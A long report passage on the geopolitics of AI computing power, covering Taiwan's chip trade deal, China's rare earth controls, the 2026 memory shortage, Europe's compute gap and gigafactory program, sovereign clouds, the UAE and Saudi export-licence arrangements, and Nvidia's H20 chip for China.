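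TSMC said in 2025 that Arizona would eventually hold about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips. That was before the latest $100 billion, but TSMC is also expanding at home, with plans for 13 new fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six abroad. Taiwan's government has said it wants TSMC's foreign plants to stay two generations behind those on the island. This is a reasonable policy for Taiwan, which would have less reason to expect American help if America no longer needed its chips.

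The trade deal between the two governments encourages the opposite. Under the terms announced in January 2026, the United States agreed to lower its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. In return, Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan would support another $250 billion of investment with credit guarantees. While a Taiwanese company is building a US fab, it can import chips equal to up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity free of any special chip tariffs. Once the fab is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. In February the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that the general rate was based on, but chip tariffs come under a different law.

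How much the deal has achieved is debatable. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the deal for TSMC's latest pledge. When an analyst asked when the new plants would open, Wei replied that the schedule "will depend on the market situation". Tariffs on servers would do little to slow American AI in any case. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan would reduce the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt US data center by $172 million, or less than 2%, if buyers bore 60% of the tariff. A year's delay in opening the data center would cost about $550 million.

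### China's hold on rare earths

China can also put pressure on this supply chain, because it refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and other parts of chipmaking machines. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of them. In October it announced much wider controls, which added five more metals. Like the American foreign direct product rule, the new controls also covered foreign-made goods, in this case if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Exports for making advanced chips would face case-by-case review.

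The United States had also just widened its controls. On 30 September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them. This "affiliates rule" would have covered many Chinese subsidiaries. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, China paused its October controls for a year, and BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the affiliates rule until 9 November 2026. This is probably the clearest case so far of another country's control over materials limiting how the United States uses its control over chips.

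On 9 November 2026, a day before its one-year pause on new rare earth export controls was due to end, China extended the pause until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reports that China and the United States formalized an extension of their wider trade truce at the same time. Two weeks later, China also extended its pause on export controls for gallium, germanium and antimony, which also have uses in chips, until 27 January, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A ban on sales to the US military remains in force.

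The truce also left the April 2025 licence requirements in place, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). They cover dysprosium and terbium, which strong magnets need to keep working when hot. Exporters of either metal still have to ask Beijing's permission for each sale.

### The memory shortage

In 2026, many buyers ran short of memory chips even though no government blocked a shipment. Ordinary memory, called DRAM, is much closer to a commodity than AI chips are, because it follows common standards and its prices are public. But three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make more than 90% of it.

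The same three companies make HBM, which takes about three times as much factory space per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. As they shifted production toward AI customers, they had less memory to sell to everyone else. TelecomLead's *Global Foundry Market Posts Strong 3Q25 Growth* cites shortages and quarterly price rises going back to mid-2025. New memory fabs take years to build, so supply couldn't grow much in time, even with high prices.

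The largest buyers had reserved their supply of memory chips. In October 2025 OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix for its Stargate data centers, with a target of up to 900,000 wafers a month, which analysts put at about 40% of the world's DRAM output. The same month SK Hynix said it had already sold all the memory it could make in 2026. In December Micron said it would close Crucial, its consumer memory brand, to supply larger customers in faster-growing markets.

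The memory shortage continued, and in June 2026 TrendForce described tight supply as the new normal because AI servers were absorbing the low-power memory that phones also use. In July it expected DRAM to stay tight in 2027. The shortage was also affecting TSMC's customers. That month Wei called AI demand "extremely robust," while sellers of cheaper consumer goods struggled with component prices.

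American cloud companies pay more for memory too, but they can afford it and they signed long contracts early. A university in a poorer country that wants a few hundred servers has the same legal right to buy as Microsoft, but it has to take what is left after those contracts are filled, at whatever the price is by then.

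## Europe: free to buy chips, yet short of computing power

The European Union is rich, allied with the United States and free to buy almost any AI chip on the market. Some of its members would have faced export caps, but the United States dropped those in May 2025. The EU is also home to ASML, whose machines print every leading AI chip. Yet the EU hosts less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute. Europe has few large AI data centers, and American companies run many of them.

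### How far behind Europe is

Europe's major AI data centers together seem to have less computing power than a single American one. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared the publicly reported European sites with one in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. It opened in October 2025 with nearly 500,000 of Amazon's own chips. The comparison is rough because companies don't report every site, but a data center big enough to change the result much would be hard to hide.

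The census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues gives a more detailed picture, though an older one. In October 2023 they listed every "cloud region" (a cluster of linked data centers in one area) of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They then checked which of five Nvidia chips customers could rent in each, and interviewed ten experts about the results. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, but only 101 regions, in 30 countries, had any of the chips. They sorted the world's countries by the best chip on offer:

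| Group | Best chips for rent | Countries | EU members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 or H100, suited to training | 17, including the United States and China | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Sweden |
| Compute South | V100 from 2017, better suited to running models | 13 | None |
| Compute Desert | None | All others | The other 21 |

The EU had 11 regions with these chips, compared with 22 in the United States and 27 in China. Only one EU region, in the Netherlands, offered the H100.

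The census counts places rather than chips, and it covers only the big cloud companies. Finland therefore falls in the Compute Desert even though it hosts LUMI, a public supercomputer with 11,912 AI chips from the American company AMD. But the experts thought that American regions had more chips of each type than regions elsewhere, so a count of chips would probably make Europe look worse. A later Oxford census of nine providers found 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips, in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* (Deloitte's account gives 34 countries).

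### Why companies build elsewhere

Connecting to the electricity grid takes a long time in much of Europe. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large AI data center typically takes 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. A site that draws as much power as a city may need new transmission lines and transformers, and a large transformer can take years to arrive. Many American developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site, which can save a year or more. The researchers think American timelines would be closer to Germany's without that option.

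Electricity is also expensive in Europe. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that EU companies paid two to three times as much for it as American ones. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, doubling the electricity price costs a 100-megawatt American data center $441 million over its life, compared with about $550 million for a year's delay. If these costs rise in proportion to the price increase and the length of the delay, tripling the price would cost about $880 million, and Germany's extra 18 months of delay would cost about $825 million. Price may therefore matter as much as delay in the worst-placed countries, though the researchers rank delay first. Germany comes last of the ten countries they studied, and Finland, which has cheap power and a cool climate, does far better.

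Permits add to the wait, because the 42 months do not include early land and planning permission. In 2022, Meta dropped a plan for a huge data center on Dutch farmland after local protests, and the Dutch government stopped new sites of that size in most of the country.

European AI companies also have much less money than American ones. Europe's best-known developer of large models, the French company Mistral, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025. OpenAI had announced a $40 billion funding round that March.

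This affects construction because a developer usually wants a large customer to sign a long lease before it builds. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) cites a European Commission assessment that new data center space in Europe often goes to the American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because their contracts pay back the investment faster. Those companies can train their models almost anywhere. One of the Oxford group's explanations for the American lead is that cloud companies put their best chips in the United States because the first big AI developers were there, and developers elsewhere could use those chips over the internet with little loss of performance.

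The lack of customers may be a bigger obstacle than the grid. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, 5% more revenue raises a data center's lifetime value by about 8.5%, or $850 million. A one-year delay lowers it by less than that. Faster permits would help Europe, but they wouldn't create a European company that needs 100,000 chips.

### AI factories and gigafactories

The EU has two programs to add computing power, both run by its supercomputing body, EuroHPC. The smaller one, "AI factories", gives start-ups and researchers access to public supercomputers and help using them. According to EuroHPC slides, the investment is €2.6 billion for 19 AI factories in 16 countries and 13 smaller support centers attached to them, called "antennas". The most powerful machine in the program, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

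The "gigafactories" would be much larger. The EU wants up to seven, four with at least 75,000 AI chips each and three with at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). If all seven were built at the minimum sizes, they would have 600,000 chips in total. That is not many more than New Carlisle had when it opened, though each chip would be much faster.

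The headline budget is €30 billion, of which €20 billion would be private money. The EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member states must at least match. Another €4 billion depends on the EU budget after 2027, which governments have not yet agreed. The Commission estimates that each gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion.

Public money would pay for computing time rather than construction. The EU can promise to buy time worth up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the participating countries would have to buy at least as much as the EU. For €3 billion of equipment, the EU would buy up to €510 million of computing time. The companies would have to finance the whole site before receiving any of this money, and find other customers for the remaining capacity.

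Most of the chips will probably be American. The Commission's announcement, republished by the documentation center CDE Almería, allows hardware from Europe or "likeminded countries" and mentions letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Economía Digital's *La Unión Europea veta a las empresas chinas* (2026) reports that American, British, Japanese and Indian companies may take part but Chinese ones may not. In November Brussels demanded more powerful chips, which pushed bidders toward Nvidia's most expensive models, according to Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Europe has no close substitute. The French company SiPearl designs processors for European supercomputers, but they are general-purpose, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

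Progress on the EU's gigafactories has been slow. In June 2025 the Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building them, but the EU opened its call for bids only on 30 July 2026, with a deadline of 12 November. By comparison, OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running an estimated 100,000 of them by that December.

The EU's call for AI gigafactories had received no bids by late October, and its deadline was moved to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Companies often bid at the last moment, so this is less alarming than it sounds. In November EuroHPC gave bidders for the first of the call's two lots until 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish committing their money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial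 Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports another extension, to 30 December, which presumably applies to the second lot. EuroHPC expects the sites to open within 18 months of selection, so the first would probably start work in the second half of 2028.

One of the likely bids comes from Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton, as Stan (2026) reports in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*. They would link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden and run them as one gigafactory. They could then draw electricity in several places, but because the chips would be far apart, the gigafactory would be better suited to inference than to a single large training run.

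A gigafactory would still make a great difference to European research. One with 75,000 chips of the H100's generation could repeat the Apertus training run in a little over three days. With chips about two and a half times as fast, roughly the B300's level, it could complete a training run as large as Grok 4's in about 100 days. But Grok 4 came out in 2025, and the largest training runs keep growing. A gigafactory that opens in 2028 could probably train good models, but not the largest of that year.

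### Who controls a data center in Europe

A data center in Europe may still be partly under American control. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) separate three questions that debates about sovereignty often mix up: where the data center is, which country its owner comes from, and which country supplied its chips.

JUPITER is in Germany and owned by European public bodies, but its AI chips come from Nvidia, a US company. An Amazon data center in Frankfurt is European only in its location. Location decides whose planning, tax and privacy laws apply. Ownership matters because a government can give orders to its own companies even when they operate abroad. The origin of the chips matters most when the owner wants to replace or add to them.

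American companies own or run a large share of the computing power outside the United States. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collects public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment. Projects operated by domestic companies accounted for 11%. Among projects with reported AI uses, American companies operated 27% of the projects, with 56% of the investment. The search ended in 2024 and found no operator for projects with 36% of the total investment, so the real American share could be higher.

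### What a "sovereign cloud" protects against

American cloud companies have responded to European worries with "sovereign clouds", which promise customers more control over their data. Customers face two separate risks, that the US government might obtain their data and that it might stop an American company from serving them.

The first risk comes mainly from the CLOUD Act of 2018. If US authorities have a valid warrant, an American company must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is on a server in Paris. The company can challenge the order in court. In June 2025 Microsoft France's legal director told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French approval, but added that this had not happened.

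The second risk became more concrete in 2025, when the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to a Microsoft email account after US sanctions. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. The court later decided to move to German office software.

Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, describe three types of sovereign cloud, with Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud as a special case of the second. They protect against the two risks to different degrees:

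| Type of cloud | Example | If US authorities want data | If Washington orders a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American company runs it, with extra controls | Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud | The company may have to hand data over, but can't read it if only the customer has the keys | The service could stop |
| An American company owns it, and separate staff in the EU run it | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Some protection, but the parent company is American | It may keep running, but its owner is still subject to US orders |
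| A European company runs it on American technology | S3NS and Bleu in France | Much stronger protection | It can keep running, but may lose software updates |
| Local staff run it, disconnected from the provider's network | Google Distributed Cloud | Strong protection if the provider has no access | It can keep running until it needs updates or parts |

Encryption protects stored files better than it protects data an AI model is processing. A hospital can keep encrypted records in an American cloud and hold the keys itself, but an AI model normally has to read them unencrypted. "Confidential computing" helps by decrypting the records only inside a protected part of the chip, though the hospital then has to trust the chip's maker.

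The French partnerships deal with ownership more directly. The French defense company Thales owns most of S3NS, which uses Google's technology, and French companies own Bleu, which uses Microsoft's. Both have sought France's strictest cloud security certificate, which caps non-European ownership at 24% for any one shareholder and 39% in total. These limits make it much harder to argue in a US court that an American company controls the data.

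Microsoft and Amazon have promised to go to court against any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues see such promises as an admission that the companies' own sovereign clouds remain under US jurisdiction. And no type of sovereign cloud guarantees a supply of new American chips.

### Is independence worth the money?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a government gains real power from having data centers on its territory. It can tax them, inspect them and set conditions for their use, and it has more influence over a company that has spent billions there than over one that serves it from another continent. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform says the bloc relies on non-EU countries for over 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. Supporters of more independence can also point to June 2026, when foreign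 users lost access to Anthropic's top models.

Critics doubt that gigafactories would make Europe much more independent. Open Future notes that American cloud companies may be their main early customers, and that the services these companies sell from the sites may be exempt from the program's sovereignty conditions. The EU is also assuming that European companies will eventually need computing power on this scale. If they don't, taxpayers will have helped build data centers mainly for the American companies whose dominance the EU wanted to reduce.

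Even Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who want more data centers in allied countries, oppose spending scarce public money on such a profitable industry and would rather have governments speed up permits and grid connections. Most of the cost is the same everywhere, so a subsidy has to be very large to change where a company builds. CSET's view that adopting AI can matter more than sovereignty over it is another reason not to subsidize data centers, since the money could instead help hospitals and small companies use existing models.

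Public spending is easier to justify for running models than for training the largest ones. Chips that a European government already owns will keep working if the United States stops selling new ones, and with open-weight models they could support essential services for years. Supporting those services would take far fewer chips than seven gigafactories would hold. A site for frontier training offers less protection against a cutoff, because it would need a new generation of American chips every few years to keep up. It may still be a good investment if it attracts enough customers, but private investors can take most of that risk.

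## The Gulf states: buying chips by US permission

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has much of what Europe lacks for building AI data centers: plentiful energy, empty land, a government that can approve projects quickly and state investment funds that can pay for them. But since 2023 it has needed US permission to import the best chips, while most of Europe has not. Saudi Arabia has similar advantages and needs the same permission, but has received less of it. Neither country makes advanced chips, so both have had to bargain with Washington.

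### G42's break with China

In October 2023, BIS extended its licence requirement for exports of advanced AI chips to China to cover more than 40 other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. US officials feared that Chinese companies would smuggle chips through these countries or use them there.

The requirement was a serious problem for G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, which had bought equipment from Huawei and invested in Chinese technology companies. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. In December 2023 the company's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 could not work with both sides and would phase out Chinese hardware. Its investment fund also sold its Chinese holdings, reportedly including a stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat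 on its board, and the two companies made binding security commitments to the US and UAE governments.

G42 made this concession well before many chips arrived. Microsoft later said that it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s into the UAE under Biden-era licences, which were held by Microsoft rather than G42. Those chips equal about 6,800 H100s by total processing performance (TPP), the US government's measure, which is fewer than Switzerland has in its Alps supercomputer.

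### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, the worldwide export cap that the Trump administration soon abandoned. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could have unlimited chips. Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could get practically none. All other countries were in the middle tier, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and 16 of the EU's 27 members.

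Each middle-tier country had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the cap works out as:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

That was the limit for a whole country over three years. With all 50,000 chips in one data center, a government could have repeated the Apertus training run in five days, but a run as large as Grok 4's would have taken about a year. Because the cap was on total performance, it allowed fewer chips as chips got faster. Nvidia's B200 scores about 36,000 on the performance measure, so a country could have imported only about 22,000 of them.

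The rule had several exceptions. A government could double its cap by promising to protect the chips to American standards. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year, did not count toward the cap. A company from a middle-tier country could apply for a separate allowance, which the White House put at up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years. Trusted American cloud companies could also build in the middle tier, but could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one country there. For the Gulf states, which planned very large data centers, the exceptions would probably have mattered more than the basic cap.

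The Biden administration wanted the rule to stop smuggling and keep the training of the best models in the United States and allied countries. Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft objected that it would drive buyers to Chinese suppliers. That objection was weak in the short run, because Huawei had few chips to spare for export, but stronger over ten years. The European Commission objected that the rule treated EU members differently from one another.

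In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. By July 2026 it had given up on a replacement, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). On 19 November 2026, BIS issued a new rule that mainly concerns Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad and formally removes most of the earlier one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

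BIS's decision not to enforce the rule let most middle-tier countries buy chips freely again. The Gulf states were no longer subject to the cap but still needed licences, because BIS kept enforcing its 2023 requirement.

### The May 2025 agreements

On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, President Trump attended the unveiling of a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 10-square-mile site with nuclear, solar and gas power. Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reports that the campus at full size could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. That is close to the output of Barakah, the country's only nuclear plant, which has four reactors.

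The US government also agreed to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips a year, as Egan notes. Reuters reported at the time that a fifth of them would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building in the country. G42 alone could therefore get 100,000 chips a year, twice the number of H100s that the Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed the whole country over three years.

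In return, the UAE accepted limits on how the campus would work. G42 builds it, but American companies help operate it. OpenAI and Oracle are to run the first large part, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. The two governments reserved the computing power for "US hyperscalers" (the largest American cloud companies) and for cloud providers that they approve. The governments also promised to tighten "know-your-customer" checks, which require an operator to find out who is renting its chips. Otherwise, a Chinese company could use the chips through a front company while they stayed in Abu Dhabi.

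Those American companies would also serve foreign users. The Commerce Department noted in its announcement that nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE, so the campus could run models for users in India, East Africa and the Middle East with little delay. But on most of the campus, an Emirati company would use the computing power as a customer of Microsoft or Oracle, much as it would if the chips were in Texas.

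The UAE also agreed to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. If it builds all 5 gigawatts in Abu Dhabi, it must support at least another 5 in America. This commitment addresses one of Egan's main worries, that undemocratic countries with money, energy and few planning restrictions could overtake the United States in computing power.

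The Saudi agreements were looser. Egan counts more than $80 billion of AI investment in both directions, but it was spread across separate deals between companies. The main Saudi company is Humain, which the kingdom's Public Investment Fund set up that month.

### From licences to a list of approved companies

The chips were slow to arrive. In September 2025 BIS licensed Microsoft to send the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s to the UAE. Bloomberg reported in October that BIS had approved the first exports under the May agreement, for American companies' projects, after the UAE had made firm plans for matching investment. G42 had to wait until November, when BIS authorized exports of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain, subject to security and reporting requirements.

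Those 35,000 chips can do roughly the work of 87,500 H100s, so G42's licence alone allowed more computing power than the Diffusion Rule's basic cap. But the Gulf companies wanted far more. Earlier the same day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips (Hancock 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*), and its licence covered about 6% of that.

In July 2026, BIS went much further for the UAE. It moved the country into a group of close partners called A:5 and published a list of organizations that can receive AI chips there without a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the terms:

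| Recipient in the UAE | Can it import AI chips without a licence? | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | None |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | 6 April 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise |
| MGX, a state-backed investment company | No, but BIS intends to "favorably review" its applications | – |
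| Other companies, including state-owned ones | No, but they can ask BIS to add them to the list | – |

The exemption applies only if every end user of the chips is on the list. An Emirati bank or state oil company that wants its own cluster still needs a licence, even though the country now has a better status.

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the change partly by the UAE's military help. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the strikes on Iran that the United States and Israel began in February 2026. The UAE is the only country in the A:5 group that belongs to none of the international export-control regimes (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Saudi Arabia and Israel are not in the group at all. Good export controls were therefore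 probably not enough to win this status, and the UAE's political and military alignment with Washington seems to have mattered a great deal.

The earlier licences for G42 were contentious in Washington partly because the company could have served Chinese customers, and a former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new system leaves no room for that debate within the administration. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family. MGX had also used that company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). If these investments helped the UAE get chips, which is unproven, another country could not count on getting the same terms by copying the UAE's security measures.

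Under an unusual condition, G42 and Core42 must become "U.S. companies" or apply again to keep G42's approval after 6 April 2027. Morgan Lewis notes that BIS has not defined the phrase. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that G42's executives have held early talks with American companies about selling a majority stake. The UAE may therefore have to choose between keeping control of its leading AI company and keeping that company's easy access to chips.

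Humain could face the same choice later. Mohammed Soliman, an analyst of Gulf technology policy, told Hancock that Humain is seeking outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement like G42's. Morgan Lewis also expects the UAE rule to be the model for other countries in the region.

### What is running in late 2026

The 5-gigawatt campus is not yet running. In June its backers expected the first phase to start operating before the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*. On 8 December, G42's data center company, Khazna, announced that it had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, which would be 4% of the planned capacity. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the buildings are now entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and equipment. *UAE–US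 AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna is also about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt AI data center in the emirate of Ajman.

Even 200 megawatts can run a lot of chips. In October 2026 Humain announced plans for about 27,000 Nvidia chips using up to 84 megawatts. That is about 3 kilowatts a chip, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the two Abu Dhabi buildings could run about 64,000 chips, well over twice as many as Europe's JUPITER has.

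For now, much of the UAE's advanced computing power probably belongs to American cloud companies. Microsoft has said it uses its chips there to run models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. An Emirati ministry can use these models, which may be all it needs, but it depends on Microsoft for the service.

Saudi Arabia is further behind. Humain is serving customers with some AMD chips, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. It has also begun building the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea, as MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports. Humain aims to have 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030. In early 2026, all the data centers in the kingdom, including those not built for AI, had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts.

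American customers are important in Saudi Arabia too. Of the 84 megawatts in Humain's October plan, 50 are for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI has also announced a 500-megawatt data center with Humain. Saudi money is also limited. The Public Investment Fund has told its companies to rely less on the state. Humain is trying to raise $2.5 billion from other investors and plans to sell shares to the public.

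The war with Iran has added a danger that European data centers don't face. In March, Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and their services were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a target in a video that showed its position beside an air base that American forces use.

The UAE has since been revising its plan, according to a Reuters report that Stan (2026) summarizes in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*. It would build smaller sites around the country instead of one campus, some underground or inside mountains, with their own air defenses. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or what it would cost. Separate sites would be harder to destroy but, like the proposed Nordic-Baltic gigafactory's sites, less suitable for a single large training run.

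### Real access, or access that Washington can end?

The UAE has gained easier access to advanced chips. In 2023 it needed a licence for each sale. Three years later, its government and main AI company can import chips without one, on terms the UAE could not have bought at any price under the Diffusion Rule's basic cap. If G42 receives all 35,000 GB300s its licence allows, it will have more computing power than almost any European public body.

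But Washington can take most of this back. BIS introduced the July rule without public consultation, which US law does not require for such rules, and put it into force the same day. A later administration could remove a company from the list just as quickly. The November 2026 rule shows the risk, since it also imposed new licence requirements on five countries, including Singapore and Brazil. After a cutoff, the UAE would keep its existing chips but get no newer ones.

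The American-run sites are even more exposed, because the US government can give orders to the companies that operate them. Under the split Reuters reported in 2025, American companies would get four fifths of the imported chips. The UAE is mainly a landlord on that part of the campus. It gets rent, jobs and some influence, but the computing power belongs to the American companies.

Supporters of the Gulf's strategy can reply that hosting data centers also gives a country leverage. Once OpenAI or Microsoft relies on a gigawatt of data center capacity in Abu Dhabi, the UAE could raise the price of electricity, delay the next building or threaten to close the site. The companies would then have a strong reason to lobby Washington against any cutoff. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make a similar point about host governments in general.

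This leverage is probably small so far. If American companies brought in their full 400,000 chips a year, all of the GB300's class, they would add computing power equal to about a million H100s. The world had the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s at Stanford HAI's last count. If that total kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would gain 39 million in the next year, and the Emirati sites would account for less than 3% of the increase. The matching investments further reduce the UAE's leverage because they give American companies at least as much new capacity at home. The war also reduces it by giving every tenant a reason to keep a backup elsewhere.

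The Gulf's money may give it more leverage than its land. MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and American AI companies need enormous amounts of capital. The US government values the UAE's direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. However, much of that wealth is in American companies and property, which Washington could freeze in a serious dispute. The Gulf states also have no supplier that could replace Nvidia at this scale, while American companies can look for money and electricity in many other countries.

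## Nvidia's H20 and H200: selling chips to China

The UAE made large concessions to get Nvidia's chips, but China's government has refused many of them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026 it eased the limits enough for Nvidia to sell China the H200, which is similar to the H100 but has more memory. Beijing let in only a small number, and in November Nvidia stopped shipping them.

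### A chip designed around the rules

The first US limits, in October 2022, covered chips that had both fast arithmetic and fast links to other chips. Nvidia kept selling to China by making versions with slower links, the A800 and H800. A year later BIS dropped the condition about links and tightened the limits on arithmetic. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) lists the thresholds, which depend on a chip's total processing performance (TPP) and the area of its silicon. For a piece of silicon as large as Nvidia's, the new limit was 2,400 TPP.

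Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368. It has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it has 20% more memory and can read it about 20% faster. Here it is beside the H200 and the newer B200, which Nvidia may not sell to China:

| | H20 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | About 15,800 | About 36,000 |
| 16-bit operations a second | 148 trillion | 989 trillion | 2,250 trillion |
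| Memory | 96 GB | 141 GB | 180 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | About 8 TB/s |

The B200 has 15 times the H20's processing score but only twice its memory bandwidth. The difference matters because a model runs in two stages that depend on different parts of the chip. The model first reads the user's prompt and can process all the tokens at once, so the speed of this stage depends on how fast the chip can do arithmetic. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to reread the parameters for each token, so the speed of this stage depends mostly on memory bandwidth.

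The larger version of Apertus, the Swiss model, fits on two H20s or two H100s. At the chips' rated speeds, one user would wait this long:

| Task | Two H20s | Two H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Read a 10,000-token document | 4.7 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Write one token | 17.5 milliseconds | 21 milliseconds |

The H20s are much slower at reading the document but slightly faster at writing. This makes them a reasonable choice for models that "reason" at length, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer.

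The H100s regain their advantage when many people use the model at once. A chip can read the parameters once and use them to produce tokens for several users, so total output rises with the number of users until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. That happens at about 37 users for the two H20s and nearly 300 for the H100s. In practice the H100s may run out of memory first, because each conversation takes up memory. After loading the model they have 20 gigabytes left, compared with 52 on the H20s.

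The H20 is slow for training. Running at the same share of their rated speed, 4,096 H20s would need more than 13 months for the Apertus training run, compared with 61 days for the same number of H100-generation chips.

### The H20's return to an unwilling market

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, because Chinese supercomputers might use it. The requirement also covered other chips with similar memory or link speeds, which TPP doesn't measure. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended that month. It took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock and orders it could not easily redirect to other customers.

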